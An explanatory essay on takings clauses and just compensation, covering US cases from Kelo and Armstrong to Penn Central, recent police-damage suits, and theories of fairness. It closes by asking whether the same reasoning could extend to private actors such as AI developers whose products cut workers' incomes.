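# Takings clauses and just compensation as a precedent for compensating people harmed by powerful actors

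## The power to take property and the duty to pay for it

A city that takes a house to build a road must pay the owner for it. If the same city rezones the street and the house loses a third of its value, the city usually pays nothing. In both cases, the owner loses money because of a public decision they didn't agree to. Lawyers call the first act a taking, meaning a government act that the law treats as acquiring property. Most national constitutions contain a takings clause, which sets the conditions under which the state may take property, most commonly that it must pay the owner.

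The best-known example is at the end of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Just compensation in US law normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. At first the clause bound only the federal government. The Supreme Court extended it to the states in *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad Co. v. Chicago* (1897), the first time it had done so with a guarantee in the Bill of Rights, as the Heritage Foundation notes in *Takings Clause*. James Madison included the clause in his draft of the Bill of Rights although no state had asked for it, and *Takings Clause* finds virtually no discussion of it in Congress or in the ratification debates. So the reasons for paying have come from later judges and scholars, who do not all agree.

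Other countries have similar clauses. Under Article 29 of *The Constitution of Japan* (1946), "Private property may be taken for public use upon just compensation therefor." Versteeg (2015), in *The Politics of Takings Clauses*, coded the text of the world's constitutions from 1946 to 2013 and found a takings clause in 94% of those in force in 2013. Most require payment in loose terms such as "fair" or "adequate". Italy's leaves the amount open, Iran's requires no payment, and the drafters of Canada's Charter left the clause out because they feared that judges would use it against economic legislation. South Africans disagreed over the wording when they negotiated their interim constitution of 1994. The outgoing National Party wanted full market value, while the African National Congress wanted "equitable" compensation, which would make it cheaper to redistribute land. The argument continues,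 and the South African government's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2025), which has not yet come into force, identifies cases where "nil compensation" may be just.

A strict takings clause is weak evidence that a state pays compensation. Versteeg found no relation between the strength of a clause's wording and the risk of expropriation until she accounted for what she calls fine print, such as a land-reform article elsewhere in the same constitution, and even then she found only a correlation.

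### Taking and regulating

Eminent domain is the state's power to take private property without the owner's consent. The US Constitution never mentions it, but the Supreme Court inferred it in *Kohl v. United States* (1875), partly because the takings clause's ban on taking property without payment implies that the government may take it with payment. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) traces how broadly courts have since interpreted the clause's other condition, that the taking be for a "public use".

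The leading case on "public use" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). A struggling Connecticut city wanted to take fifteen unblighted properties and redevelop the area with offices, housing and a hotel, much of it to be run by private developers. The Court held, five to four, that "public use" means public purpose and that economic development qualifies. Under the ruling, a city still may not take land from one private person merely to benefit another, even if it pays full price.

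Many states tightened their own laws in response, but the broad reading was old. In the nineteenth century, statutes known as Mill Acts let manufacturers flood the land upstream of their dams if they paid for it, and in 1906 the Court allowed a mining company to run an aerial bucket line across land it did not own. Bodies other than government departments can also use the power. In New London, a private nonprofit corporation acting in the city's name began the proceedings against the owners.

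Rezoning falls under the police power, which lets the state regulate for health, safety and welfare, normally without paying those who lose by it. This power and the power to take property both derive from the state's sovereignty, so one city council may hold both, and a great deal of money can depend on which one a court thinks it used. In 1871 the Supreme Court confined the Takings Clause to "direct appropriation" and excluded "consequential injuries resulting from the exercise of lawful power". On that view, owners beside a railway got nothing for the damage its siting and trains did to their property, and neither did a rancher who had to sell his cattle after losing his grazing land to government flooding.

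Courts now also treat some rules as regulatory takings because they burden property so heavily, even though the owner keeps possession. They mostly decide these cases by the tests of *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They treat physical intrusions much more strictly. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking in a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment filling about one and a half cubic feet on each building. In 2021 it found another in a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the state must pay. A homeowner who loses a third of a house's value to rezoning usually has no claim, even though a landlord forced to accept a small cable box does.

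The law professor Maureen Brady counts 27 US state constitutions that require payment when government "damages" property as well as when it takes it. According to an account of her work in Reason, courts have largely stripped the damage clauses of their effect.

### When the state has not offered to pay

In an ordinary condemnation, the government starts the case and so all but admits that it owes the owner something. The two sides then argue about whether the taking is for public use and how much the government must pay. Often, though, the government denies that it has taken anything, and the owner must bring a suit called inverse condemnation.

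In *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when an owner can sue for compensation in federal court. The township had passed an ordinance requiring all cemeteries, including private ones, to stay open to the public during daylight. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres with a small graveyard where her neighbours' ancestors were allegedly buried. An officer found grave markers there and notified her that she was violating the ordinance. A 1985 precedent required her to seek payment through the state courts before going to federal court, but under a 2005 precedent, losing in state court would generally bar her federal claim. The Court overruled the 1985 precedent and held that an owner has a federal claim as soon as the government takes property without paying for it.

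But it added that the government need not pay in advance. Courts will generally not stop a project so long as the owner has some way to obtain compensation afterwards. An American owner whose property is taken for a valid public purpose therefore has a right to money but cannot block the taking. The majority in *Kelo* had made the same point by quoting an earlier opinion, under which the clause mostly lets government do what it wants "so long as it pays the charge".

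### Two tests for an act that creates losers

Economists have two standard ways to judge a change of this kind. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and leaves nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

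In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) imagine a tract called Guidacres, with 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of the neighboring town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, so the park is worth $10 million to the town, while the land is worth $8 million to its owners. If the town seizes the land without paying, the result is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but it leaves the owners $8 million worse off. If the town must pay each owner $8,000, it still gains $2 million and the owners end up where they started, which is very close to a Pareto improvement.

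Compensation leaves no owner worse off only if it covers each owner's full loss. Suppose that 100 of the owners are attached to their land and would each want $12,000 for it. The owners' total loss is now $8.4 million, so the park still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but an award of $8,000 leaves each of those 100 people $4,000 short. The people who fund the award can lose as well. If the $8 million is spread evenly, each citizen pays $80, and someone who would have given only $50 for a park is $30 worse off. Real takings probably always leave a few people worse off in one of these ways.

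Another weakness of the Kaldor-Hicks test is that no one has to check whether the gains exceed the losses, and courts decline to do so. The owners in *Kelo* asked the Supreme Court to require reasonable certainty that the expected benefits would arrive, but the Court refused, reasoning that federal courts should not second-guess the wisdom of a plan. A council that can take property without paying may therefore announce that the gains exceed the losses and never learn that it was wrong. Requiring payment means the council must at least find the $8 million. This is the core of the argument that payment deters overreach, which economists have written about extensively. Versteeg summarizes the premise as being that governments take too much when compensation is too low and too little when it is too high. Economists have not agreed on the right level, and some defend paying nothing.

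### Property rules and liability rules

Calabresi and Melamed explain why a town doesn't have to buy land like any other buyer by using a distinction that lawyers still use, between property rules and liability rules. A property rule protects something when anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule protects it when someone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. Both rules can protect the same house, since a private buyer must offer a price the owner accepts, while a city using eminent domain need only pay the price the court sets.

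The argument for the second rule is that owners may hold out for more than their land is worth to them. Each Guidacres owner would accept $8,000 but can guess that the town would pay up to $10,000 a parcel, and so has a reason to hide the lower figure and demand more. If enough of them ask for more than $10,000, there is no park, although every owner would have gained from selling at $9,000. Patient bargaining might overcome this, at a cost. Calabresi and Melamed suppose that $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties would get the owners to reveal their real prices, and that another $1 million would keep non-payers out of the park. If officials could value the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, the voluntary deal would waste money.

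Under a liability rule, an owner loses the right to demand more than market value, even if the land is worth more to her. One of the owners in *Kelo*, Wilhelmina Dery, was born in her house in 1918 and had lived there all her life. Market value excludes her attachment to it. Calabresi and Melamed concede that eminent domain may pay an owner far less than she would sell for, and that officials use an "objective" price because nobody can find out the true one.

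Liability rules also let private parties impose losses without consent and pay a price that someone else sets. Drivers cannot negotiate with every pedestrian they might hit, so the law lets them drive and has a court price any injury afterwards. A factory that pollutes its neighbours, but is too useful for a court to shut down, has in effect a right to take their property with compensation. But a driver who took proper care will often owe nothing, whereas a city that takes a house for a road must pay for it even when the road is lawful, well planned and badly needed.

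### Losses outside the clause

The US takings clause binds governments and those who act with their authority. The Supreme Court in *Knick* defined inverse condemnation as a claim against a "governmental defendant", and the civil rights statute Knick sued under applies only to people who act under color of state law. A neighbour who floods a field may owe damages under tort law, but he has not violated the takings clause.

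The clause also covers only property, and only when the government takes it. Suppose a city condemns a corner shop to build a road. The owner of the building gets its market value, but many courts won't compensate the shopkeeper for lost business. Her cashier, who loses a job, has no claim because the city took nothing the cashier owned. The café across the street that relied on the shop's customers has no claim either. These losses may add up to more than the price of the building.

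Private companies can also cause such losses on a large scale. Although an AI developer cannot condemn a house, it can release a system that does the work of translators or illustrators, cutting the incomes of many people who never agreed to it and cannot easily avoid it. Those people have no claim against the developer under the clause as it stands.

The reasons behind the clause may apply more widely than the clause itself. The state acts without the owner's consent and in the public's name, under powers that the law gives it, and it can spread the cost of a road over everyone who uses it. The Armstrong principle, the courts' usual appeal to fairness, holds that a few people should not bear burdens that belong to the public as a whole, and it relies on the state's ability to spread costs. The argument from deterrence relies more on the lack of consent. Whether these reasons extend to a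 private actor depends on which features of the state's position create the duty to pay and whether a private actor can share them.

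## Armstrong v. United States and Miller v. Schoene: fairness as a reason to pay

The Armstrong principle comes from a dispute over unfinished Navy boats. The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation had a contract to build eleven boats and bought materials on credit. Under Maine law, each supplier held a lien on the boats and on the unused materials it had supplied, which let it have them seized to satisfy the debt. When Rice defaulted, the government used a term in the contract to take title to ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand, then moved them to naval shipyards in other states. Nobody paid the suppliers. Their liens were still technically valid, but they couldn't enforce them against property the US government owned.

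In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and owed just compensation for them. The government argued that the liens had been worthless because it had a prior claim on the boats for the roughly $141,000 it had advanced to Rice. But Rice had spent about $198,000 on the work, and the Court could not be sure that a sale would have left nothing for the suppliers. If the hulls and materials had sold for what Rice spent on them, about $57,000 would have remained. The government also argued that the liens were subject to its contract with Rice, but the Court answered that the suppliers had never been parties to that contract. It sent the case back for a lower court to determine what the liens had been worth.

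Three justices dissented. They agreed that the liens were property and that the suppliers had lost them, but they thought destroying the value of something was different from taking it. The majority conceded that the government can destroy property without taking it, but found a taking here because the suppliers had lost the entire value of their liens and the government had gained by their loss. The Navy got the hulls free of liens, which no private buyer could have obtained.

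The majority in Armstrong wrote that the takings clause exists to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that "in all fairness and justice" the whole public should bear. The majority did not explain why the public should bear them, and lawyers have read the sentence in two ways.

On the equal-burdens reading, the unfairness is that one citizen pays more than the others. Everyone needs a Navy and pays for it through taxes, but the suppliers also lost their liens. The Court had expressed this idea before *Armstrong*, writing in 1893 that the public may not load onto one person "more than his just share of the burdens of government".

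On the beneficiary-pays reading, the public should bear the loss because it imposed the loss for its own good. It wouldn't matter whether other people had suffered similar losses. In *Uncompensated Takings* (2019), the law professor Brian Lee thinks this reading fits the opinion better. Just before stating the principle, the Court stressed that the government had destroyed the liens "for its own advantage", and it never compared the suppliers' burdens with anyone else's.

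The suppliers get paid under both readings, but each reading has a weakness in harder cases. Equal burdens can't fully explain when the government must pay, because the law often allows unequal burdens without compensation. Property taxes fall only on people who own property, and a new rule for restaurants costs restaurants money. Thomas Merrill, another law professor, objected that some further principle must explain why only certain inequalities require payment. It is also unclear when to measure equality. Before a city chooses the route of a road, every owner in the area may face the same small risk of losing a house, but afterwards only one of them has lost a house.

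The beneficiary-pays reading avoids this problem because it covers only losses that somebody else profited from. But the state sometimes destroys property without anyone gaining, and the reading doesn't cover those losses.

### Cedars and apple orchards

In *Miller v. Schoene*, thirty-two years before *Armstrong*, the Court had allowed a state to destroy private property for other people's benefit without paying. Cedar rust is a fungus that spends part of its life on red cedars and part on apple trees. It ruins the apple's fruit and leaves but doesn't affect the cedar's value. It spreads only from one species to the other, and can travel at least two miles. The only practical way to protect an orchard was to cut down every susceptible cedar within that distance.

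Virginia passed a law for this purpose in 1914. If ten landowners in a district asked, the state entomologist had to investigate, and if he found that cedars were endangering an orchard, he had to order their owners to fell them. He ordered the Miller family to fell a large number of ornamental cedars. They appealed to a county court, which upheld the order and allowed them $100 for the cost of removing the trees. They could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the value of the standing trees or the fall in the value of their land.

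The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Justice Stone reasoned that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, because passing no law and letting the fungus go on damaging the orchards would have been "none the less a choice". Apple growing was one of the state's main industries, with many millions of dollars invested and many jobs, while few people traded in cedar. Stone concluded that a state that has to sacrifice one kind of property may save the kind its legislature thinks more valuable to the public.

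It's a good argument for felling the trees but a weak one for not paying for them. Virginia had to choose between cedars and apples, but it could have saved the apples and still compensated the Millers, perhaps with a small charge on each orchard. The Court treated the matter as an ordinary use of the police power. The Millers had brought their case under the due process clause, and Stone asked only whether the state's policy was reasonable.

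On the equal-burdens reading, the Millers have a strong claim, because they and their neighbours with cedars bore almost the whole cost of a program meant to help the state's economy. Without the law, the apple growers would have borne an unequal burden instead, but that doesn't mean Virginia had to shift all of it to the cedar owners.

The cedar owners' claim is even stronger on the beneficiary-pays reading, because it is easy to say who gained from cutting down the cedars and roughly how: the growers did, because their orchards were protected. The most promising defence of Virginia is that the cedars were harming the orchards. If the state stops a factory from poisoning a stream, the people downstream benefit, but few people think they should compensate the factory. Virginia's law did call the cedars a public nuisance. However, the Court declined to decide whether they would have been one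 under ordinary common law, and the biology makes it hard to single out the cedars as the source of the harm. The fungus needs both trees, so the orchards also kept the disease going, although it did the cedars no significant harm. Red cedar is also native to Virginia and grew there without anyone planting it.

The economist William Fischel (2004) argues from historical evidence that a widely accepted standard for such conflicts favored the use with the higher commercial value. A state could use that standard to decide which trees to cut. Fischel uses moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss, to explain why the cedar owners received less than full compensation. An owner who expected full payment could keep planting cedars beside orchards without worrying about the fungus, and the state would have to buy him out. This is a serious reason to pay less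 than full value for trees planted after the danger was known, but a much weaker one if the cedars were there before the orchard.

### Michelman's comparison of costs

Neither reading of *Armstrong* settles how to treat the many smaller losses. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the law professor Frank Michelman proposed a rule that covers them all. He started from utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the most welfare overall, and compared three quantities.

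- Efficiency gains are what the winners would pay to have the measure, minus what the losers would want in return for accepting it.
- Demoralization costs are the harm that follows when people see a loss go unpaid. The losers are unhappy because nobody compensated them, and so are people who sympathize with them. Others fear the same fate and may invest or work less as a result.
- Settlement costs are the cost of finding the people with claims, valuing what they lost and getting the money to them. They do not include the payments themselves, which move money from one person to another without using it up.

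A government that goes ahead with a measure incurs demoralization costs if it doesn't pay compensation and settlement costs if it does. Under Michelman's rule, the government should drop the measure if each of these costs exceeds the efficiency gains. Otherwise it should go ahead, and pay compensation only if settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs.

To apply this to the cedars with invented numbers, suppose the apple growers in one county would pay up to $100,000 to be rid of the trees and the cedar owners would want $30,000 in return. The efficiency gain is then $70,000. Suppose also that leaving the cedar owners unpaid would cause $20,000 of demoralization. Valuing the trees might cost $5,000 if they stand on a few estates, or $40,000 if they are scattered over hundreds of farms. Finally, suppose that in a bad year for apples the growers would pay only $45,000, which reduces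 the gain to $15,000.

| Efficiency gain | Demoralization costs | Settlement costs | What the rule recommends | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Fell the cedars and pay | $65,000 |
| $70,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Fell the cedars, don't pay | $50,000 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Fell the cedars and pay | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Leave the cedars standing | None |

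The cedar owners lose $30,000 in every row but are paid in only two. Whether they are paid depends on how expensive it would be to settle their claims and how much harm would come from not settling them. In the third row, the program is worth having only if the state pays, because without payment it would do $20,000 of harm for a gain of $15,000.

In the real case, the settlement costs look fairly low. A county court had already held a hearing about the Millers' trees and determined the cost of removing them. It could have valued the trees too, although ornamental trees are harder to value than lumber.

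Demoralization costs are much harder to estimate, and scholars disagree about what makes them large. Michelman thought people take a loss worse when the government inflicts it on purpose. David Dana and Thomas Merrill have suggested the opposite, that a loss that serves the public good may be easier to accept than one that serves no purpose. James Durham thinks a lot depends on whether the owner likes the project. A judge applying the rule would mostly be guessing at these costs, and the guess could decide the case.

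Michelman thought fairness needed a test separate from utility, and he drew on early papers by the philosopher John Rawls to propose one. A refusal to pay is fair if the person who loses ought to be able to see it as part of a consistent practice that poses less long-run risk to people like her than a practice of paying would.

A practice of not paying compensation can be better even for the people who lose by it. Suppose a homeowner loses a little when the city changes the parking rules on her street. If the city had to assess and pay for every loss of that size, her taxes would be higher, and the city would abandon many changes that would have helped her. Over a lifetime, she probably does better if nobody is compensated for such losses. This would not hold if the city demolished her house, because even many small benefits would be unlikely to make up for that.

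The Millers fall somewhere between these cases. A cedar owner can expect to benefit from some pest-control programs, and there would be fewer of them if each required large compensation payments. But the Millers' loss was concentrated, and a court was already hearing their case. The test seems to favour paying a family that lost a large stand of ornamental trees, but probably not a farmer who lost two wild cedars at the edge of a field.

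Under the utilitarian version of Michelman's rule, the government should pay because people get upset when it doesn't. Lee objects in *Uncompensated Takings* that a state could take land without paying and lower its demoralization costs through good propaganda or strict secrecy, and that the rule would recommend this if it cost less than settling claims. Michelman had already noted the problem, writing that a government could sometimes keep demoralization low by "preventing the matter from becoming widely known", even where fairness clearly called for payment.

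A utilitarian could answer that secrets get out, and that people who discover one will be more demoralized than if the government had simply refused to pay. This is often true, but it makes the wrongness of the secret taking depend on the chance of discovery, whereas most people would say the owner had a claim from the start. Michelman's fairness test avoids this problem because it depends on what the owner ought to be able to accept if she knew about the practice, so hiding it from her doesn't change the result.

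### Why the taker should be the one who pays

In his article, Lee argues against economists who would abolish compensation and leave owners to buy private insurance. He thinks their proposal is hard to answer if the only aim is to ensure that the owner gets her money, but he believes it matters who pays her.

Lee's example is a man who takes a carton of milk from a grocery store without paying. A bystander feels sorry for the shopkeeper and gives her the price of the milk. The shopkeeper has lost nothing, but the man is still a thief, as he would be if her insurer had paid her instead. He would be a customer only if he paid for the milk himself. Lee argues that a community that takes someone's land must likewise pay for it itself.

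Unlike stealing milk, taking land for a road is not wrong. If it were, the courts would forbid it or make the government give the land back. So why should the government owe anything for doing what it has a right to do?

Lee answers by asking where the right comes from. He thinks members of a community owe each other "reasonable accommodation", which means putting up with some interference when others really need it. Courts will not stop a neighbour's reasonable use of his land just because it is annoying, and someone fleeing for her life may run into a stranger's garden without trespassing. By the same reasoning, a farmer must give up his field if the town can't build a road without crossing it.

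But the other members of the community owe the farmer the same duty, so they must not impose a bigger loss on him than the road requires. The town needs his field, but it can build the road and still pay him, as towns usually do. If it refuses to pay, it breaks the same duty that gave it a right to the field. Lee calls this relational justice, because the obligation comes from the relationship between the owner and the people who benefit at his expense. This is a more developed form of the beneficiary-pays reading of *Armstrong*.

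The argument also explains why the state may tax people without compensating them. A fully refunded tax would raise no money, but the state can usually compensate landowners and still use their land.

Lee's reasoning, applied to *Miller*, reveals a gap in Justice Stone's. Even if it was necessary to fell the cedars, nobody showed that it was necessary to leave the Millers without payment for them.

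Governments change laws every day, and most changes leave someone worse off. If everyone who benefits from another person's loss must pay for it, the state might seem to owe money for nearly everything it does. Lee has two replies. The first is that no government could find and pay every loser, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Oregon voters tried something close to paying every loser for land-use rules in 2004. Lee's reply shows that some people must go unpaid, but it doesn't show which ones.

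To choose between them, Lee distinguishes losses that produce the public benefit from losses that are a side effect of it. When a state builds an expressway, the gas stations along the old highway lose customers, but the expressway would work just as well if they had kept their trade. The farmer whose field lies under the expressway gave up land that drivers now use. Lee thinks the farmer has the stronger claim when there isn't enough money for everyone. He compares this to the doctrine of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect.

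The distinction fits many of the results in existing law. It explains why the owner of a condemned shop gets paid and the owner of the café across the street does not. It would also give the Millers a strong claim, since destroying their trees was how the state saved the apples. *Armstrong* is less clear. One could say that the Navy wanted the hulls and the suppliers' loss was a side effect of getting them. But the Navy also got the hulls free of the suppliers' liens, so its gain included the value of the liens they lost.

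Some laws, however, impose a loss as a means to their goal, and the government still owes no compensation. A minimum wage helps workers by making employers pay them more. The Supreme Court used this example in *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp.* (1986) to show that a law can make one person pay for another's benefit without being a taking. Lee replies that employers have no property right in cheap labor, so the clause doesn't apply.

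This is correct as law, but it means that much depends on what counts as property, and Lee doesn't offer a theory of that. What counts has also changed over time. *Per Se Non-Takings*, another article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the abolition of slavery as a case where the law stopped recognizing something as property and paid nothing to the people who had held it. Few would now say that fairness required paying slaveholders, although they lost a great deal when slavery ended and the law had called the people they enslaved property. So we can't decide whose losses deserve payment from the legal category alone. People who lose a livelihood might say that the legal definition of property unfairly excludes their loss too, and Lee's argument about means and side effects would then matter more. It would support a conscript, whose service is the benefit, more than the owner of a gas station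 on the old highway.

### When police wreck a building

Lee argues that necessity gives the state a right to take property, but that the state must pay when it uses that right. American courts often treat necessity as a reason not to pay, which Lee's *Emergency Takings* (2015) calls a puzzle. The government must normally pay whether it confiscates property or destroys it, and it must also pay for what it confiscates in an emergency. Yet courts have repeatedly held that it owes nothing for what it destroys in an emergency. A city that commandeers a truck to fight a fire must pay for the truck, but it need not pay for a house it pulls down to stop the flames.

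Courts treat private parties differently. In the well-known Minnesota case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves threw the ship against it. The court agreed that the crew had been right to stay, but it made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock.

The rule makes most sense when a city demolishes a house that was about to burn down anyway, because the owner loses very little. Most buildings that the police damage while chasing a suspect were not about to be destroyed by anything else. The city pays the bill, not the officer on the scene, and it can pay months later. That weakens the other argument for the rule, which is that officials worried about the bill may hesitate when lives are at stake.

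In August 2022, for example, an armed fugitive threw Carlos Pena out of his Los Angeles print shop and barricaded himself inside. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, a SWAT team fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, door, roof and windows after a thirteen-hour standoff. The fugitive escaped. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that Pena claimed about $60,000 in damage. Both the city and his insurer refused to pay. Many policies exclude damage caused by the government, which weakens the argument that private insurance could replace compensation.

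Two months earlier, police in South Bend, Indiana, had fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home. Officers smashed windows, punched holes in the walls and ransacked the furniture while looking for a fugitive who had never been there. They had wrongly concluded that he was using her internet connection. Hadley estimated the damage at $16,000 or more, and her insurance covered only part of it.

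Pena and Hadley both lost in court. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Pena's claim fell outside the takings clause. According to Reason, the Ninth Circuit exempts the government from paying compensation when the police action was "necessary", while the Seventh Circuit, which decided Hadley's case, exempts any destruction of property under the police power.

It's hard to find a principle in this section that supports those results. On the equal-burdens reading of *Armstrong*, Pena and Hadley each paid thousands of dollars toward a police operation that was meant to protect everyone. Michelman's comparison also favors compensation, because settlement costs are low when a repair bill is easy to check and there are only one or two owners to pay. Moral hazard, which may explain why Virginia did not pay the Millers in full, hardly arises, because Pena could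 not have made an armed man running from the police any less likely to enter his shop.

The beneficiary-pays reading supports Pena's claim more easily than Hadley's. The police broke into Pena's print shop to catch a dangerous man, so the damage was a means to a public benefit, even though he got away. The damage to Hadley's house could not have achieved anything, because the suspect they were looking for wasn't there. If payment depends on what the public actually gained, Hadley has a weaker claim than Pena because the police made a mistake, which is absurd. A defender of this reading should say that payment depends on whether the government acted for the public's benefit, which gives Hadley as good a claim as Pena.

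The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Its *Order List* (2026) for October 19 shows that the justices declined to hear either case, which is not a ruling that the lower courts were right. On the same day, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, issued a statement in a third case, *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago*, in which the Seventh Circuit had applied its police-power exemption to parking tickets. Chicago had impounded Ryan O'Donnell's car over about $524 in unpaid tickets and sold it for $273 in scrap. Under the city's rules, it did not have to pay him for the car or subtract the $273 from his debt. Sotomayor wrote that she had "serious concerns" about the Seventh Circuit's decision. She agreed that the Court should leave it in place for now, because she wanted the lower courts to consider the question further and thought a different case would be better for answering it.

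O'Donnell's case involved no emergency such as a fire or an armed fugitive. If the police power excuses payment even without one, the exemption could cover almost anything a city does to enforce its laws.

State courts have been more willing to make governments pay. On September 9, 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court held that the state is not immune from a compensation claim just because it damaged property in an apparently valid use of the police power, according to the law blog inversecondemnation. The owner can now pursue her claim, though she may still lose.

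Vicki Baker did win, but under Texas law. In July 2020 a SWAT team pursuing a fugitive destroyed her home in McKinney, Texas. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas found that the city had taken her property under the Fifth Amendment, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in 2023. It held that the amendment requires no payment when officers have to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2024. Baker then asked the district court for judgment under the Texas Constitution, which covers damage to property as well as takings. The court agreed, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed on May 22, 2026, so McKinney must pay for the house. The Fifth Circuit's opinion is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent. The Institute for Justice, which represents both Baker and Pena, called it a strong rebuke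 of the city's argument that it could avoid paying.

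## Penn Central v. New York City: when a rule that lowers value counts as a taking

The police wrecked Vicki Baker's house, but governments far more often cost owners money without touching their property, by restricting how they may use it. For a long time the Supreme Court refused to call such losses takings, however large. It changed its position in 1922, in a dispute over the coal under a family's house.

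### Coal under a house

The Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of some land in 1878 and kept the right to remove all the coal underneath. In the deed, the buyer accepted the risk of surface damage from mining and gave up any claim against the company for it. The Mahon family held their house under that deed. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which banned any mining of anthracite, a hard coal, that made inhabited houses sink. When the company warned the Mahons that it was about to mine under their house, they sued to stop it.

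In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1922) ruled for the company. Justice Holmes granted the state's main point, that "Government hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every loss of value that a change in the law causes. But he thought there had to be a limit, or the Constitution would no longer protect property at all. He concluded that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking".

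Holmes thought the Kohler Act went too far mainly because the company lost so much. Coal is worth owning only if the owner can mine it at a profit, so making it unprofitable to mine is very close to taking it. He also thought the public had little at stake. The case concerned one private house, and the company's warning gave the family time to get out. The act didn't apply where the coal company owned the surface too, unless someone else's buildings stood within 150 feet. Finally, the Mahons owned only the surface, and the act gave them a right to have it supported that nobody had paid for.

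Holmes contrasted the act with an older law that made neighboring mines each leave a wall of coal along their boundary, to protect the workers in one if the other flooded. Each owner gave up some coal and got some protection in return. Holmes called this an "average reciprocity of advantage", and lawyers still use the phrase for rules that burden and benefit roughly the same people.

Justice Brandeis dissented. He thought mining that makes a town sink is a public danger, and that a state may forbid a dangerous use of land without paying for it. If digging coal released poisonous gas, nobody would expect the state to buy the coal fields before stopping the digging. The owner need not get anything in return except "the advantage of living and doing business in a civilized community". Brandeis also defended the exception that Holmes found suspicious, because a company that owns the buildings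 above its mine already has a good reason not to sink them.

Brandeis also disagreed with how Holmes measured the loss. Holmes looked at the coal that the company had to leave in the ground, all of which was lost to it. Brandeis wanted to compare the value of that coal with the value of the whole property, including the surface and the coal the company could still dig. By that measure the loss might have been negligible, and the company had offered no evidence that it wasn't.

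Pennsylvania never had to pay anyone, because the Court instead held the act invalid where a company had kept the right to mine. The company could go ahead, and the Mahons bore the risk again. Holmes also didn't explain how far a regulation can go before it counts as a taking. FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* notes that the Court upheld a very similar limit on coal mining 65 years later, on the ground that the newer law identified important public interests.

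### The tower above Grand Central

New York City's 1965 Landmarks Preservation Law let an eleven-member commission designate a building as a landmark after a hearing. The owner then had to keep the outside in good repair and get the commission's permission before altering it. The city didn't buy the buildings or pay for their upkeep.

In August 1967, New York City designated Grand Central Terminal, an eight-story railroad station that opened in 1913, a landmark. Its owner, the Penn Central Transportation Company, objected but did not challenge the designation in court. In January 1968 the company leased the space above the station to a developer for 50 years. The developer would pay $1 million a year while it built an office tower and at least $3 million a year afterwards. The tower would displace shops that paid $700,000 to $1 million a year in rent, so Penn Central stood to gain at least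 $2 million a year once it was built.

The architect Marcel Breuer drew two versions of the tower. One had 55 stories and rested on the station's roof. The other had 53 stories and required demolishing part of the station, including its 42nd Street front. Both apparently complied with the zoning rules. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses over four days and rejected both, calling a 55-story tower balanced above the ornate facade "an aesthetic joke".

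The city did give the company the right to build more on other lots. Zoning limits how much floor space an owner may build on each lot, but the owner of a landmark could transfer its unused allowance to certain nearby lots and exceed their usual limits. Planners call these allowances transferable development rights. Penn Central owned several hotels and office buildings in the area, and at least eight parcels could receive the rights. New York's courts found that one or two of those parcels were suitable for new office buildings.

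Penn Central sued and won in the trial court, then lost in two state appeals courts. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against it, six to three, in *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978).

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, quoted the Armstrong principle and admitted that the Court had never found a "set formula" for applying it. He rejected the company's argument that the airspace was separate property and that the city had taken all of it. He also denied that the city had singled the company out. The commission had designated over 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts under one citywide plan, and Brennan thought the company benefited from the plan along with everyone else.

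The remaining question was how much the company had lost. The company accepted that it could earn a "reasonable return" from the station as it stood, and Brennan added that it might still get permission for a smaller tower. During argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, the company's lawyer said both sides agreed that the company could not build over the station at all. He later conceded that the commission had never ruled out a 20-story tower like the one in the station's original design.

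Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, thought this was the kind of case the takings clause was for. New York had over a million buildings and had designated about 400 as landmarks. Ordinary zoning lowers the value of a lot but also restricts the neighbors, so most owners get some benefit in return. Penn Central couldn't build a tower, even though its neighbors could. If the city had spread the cost over its roughly seven million residents, even $3 million a year would have come to less than fifty cents each.

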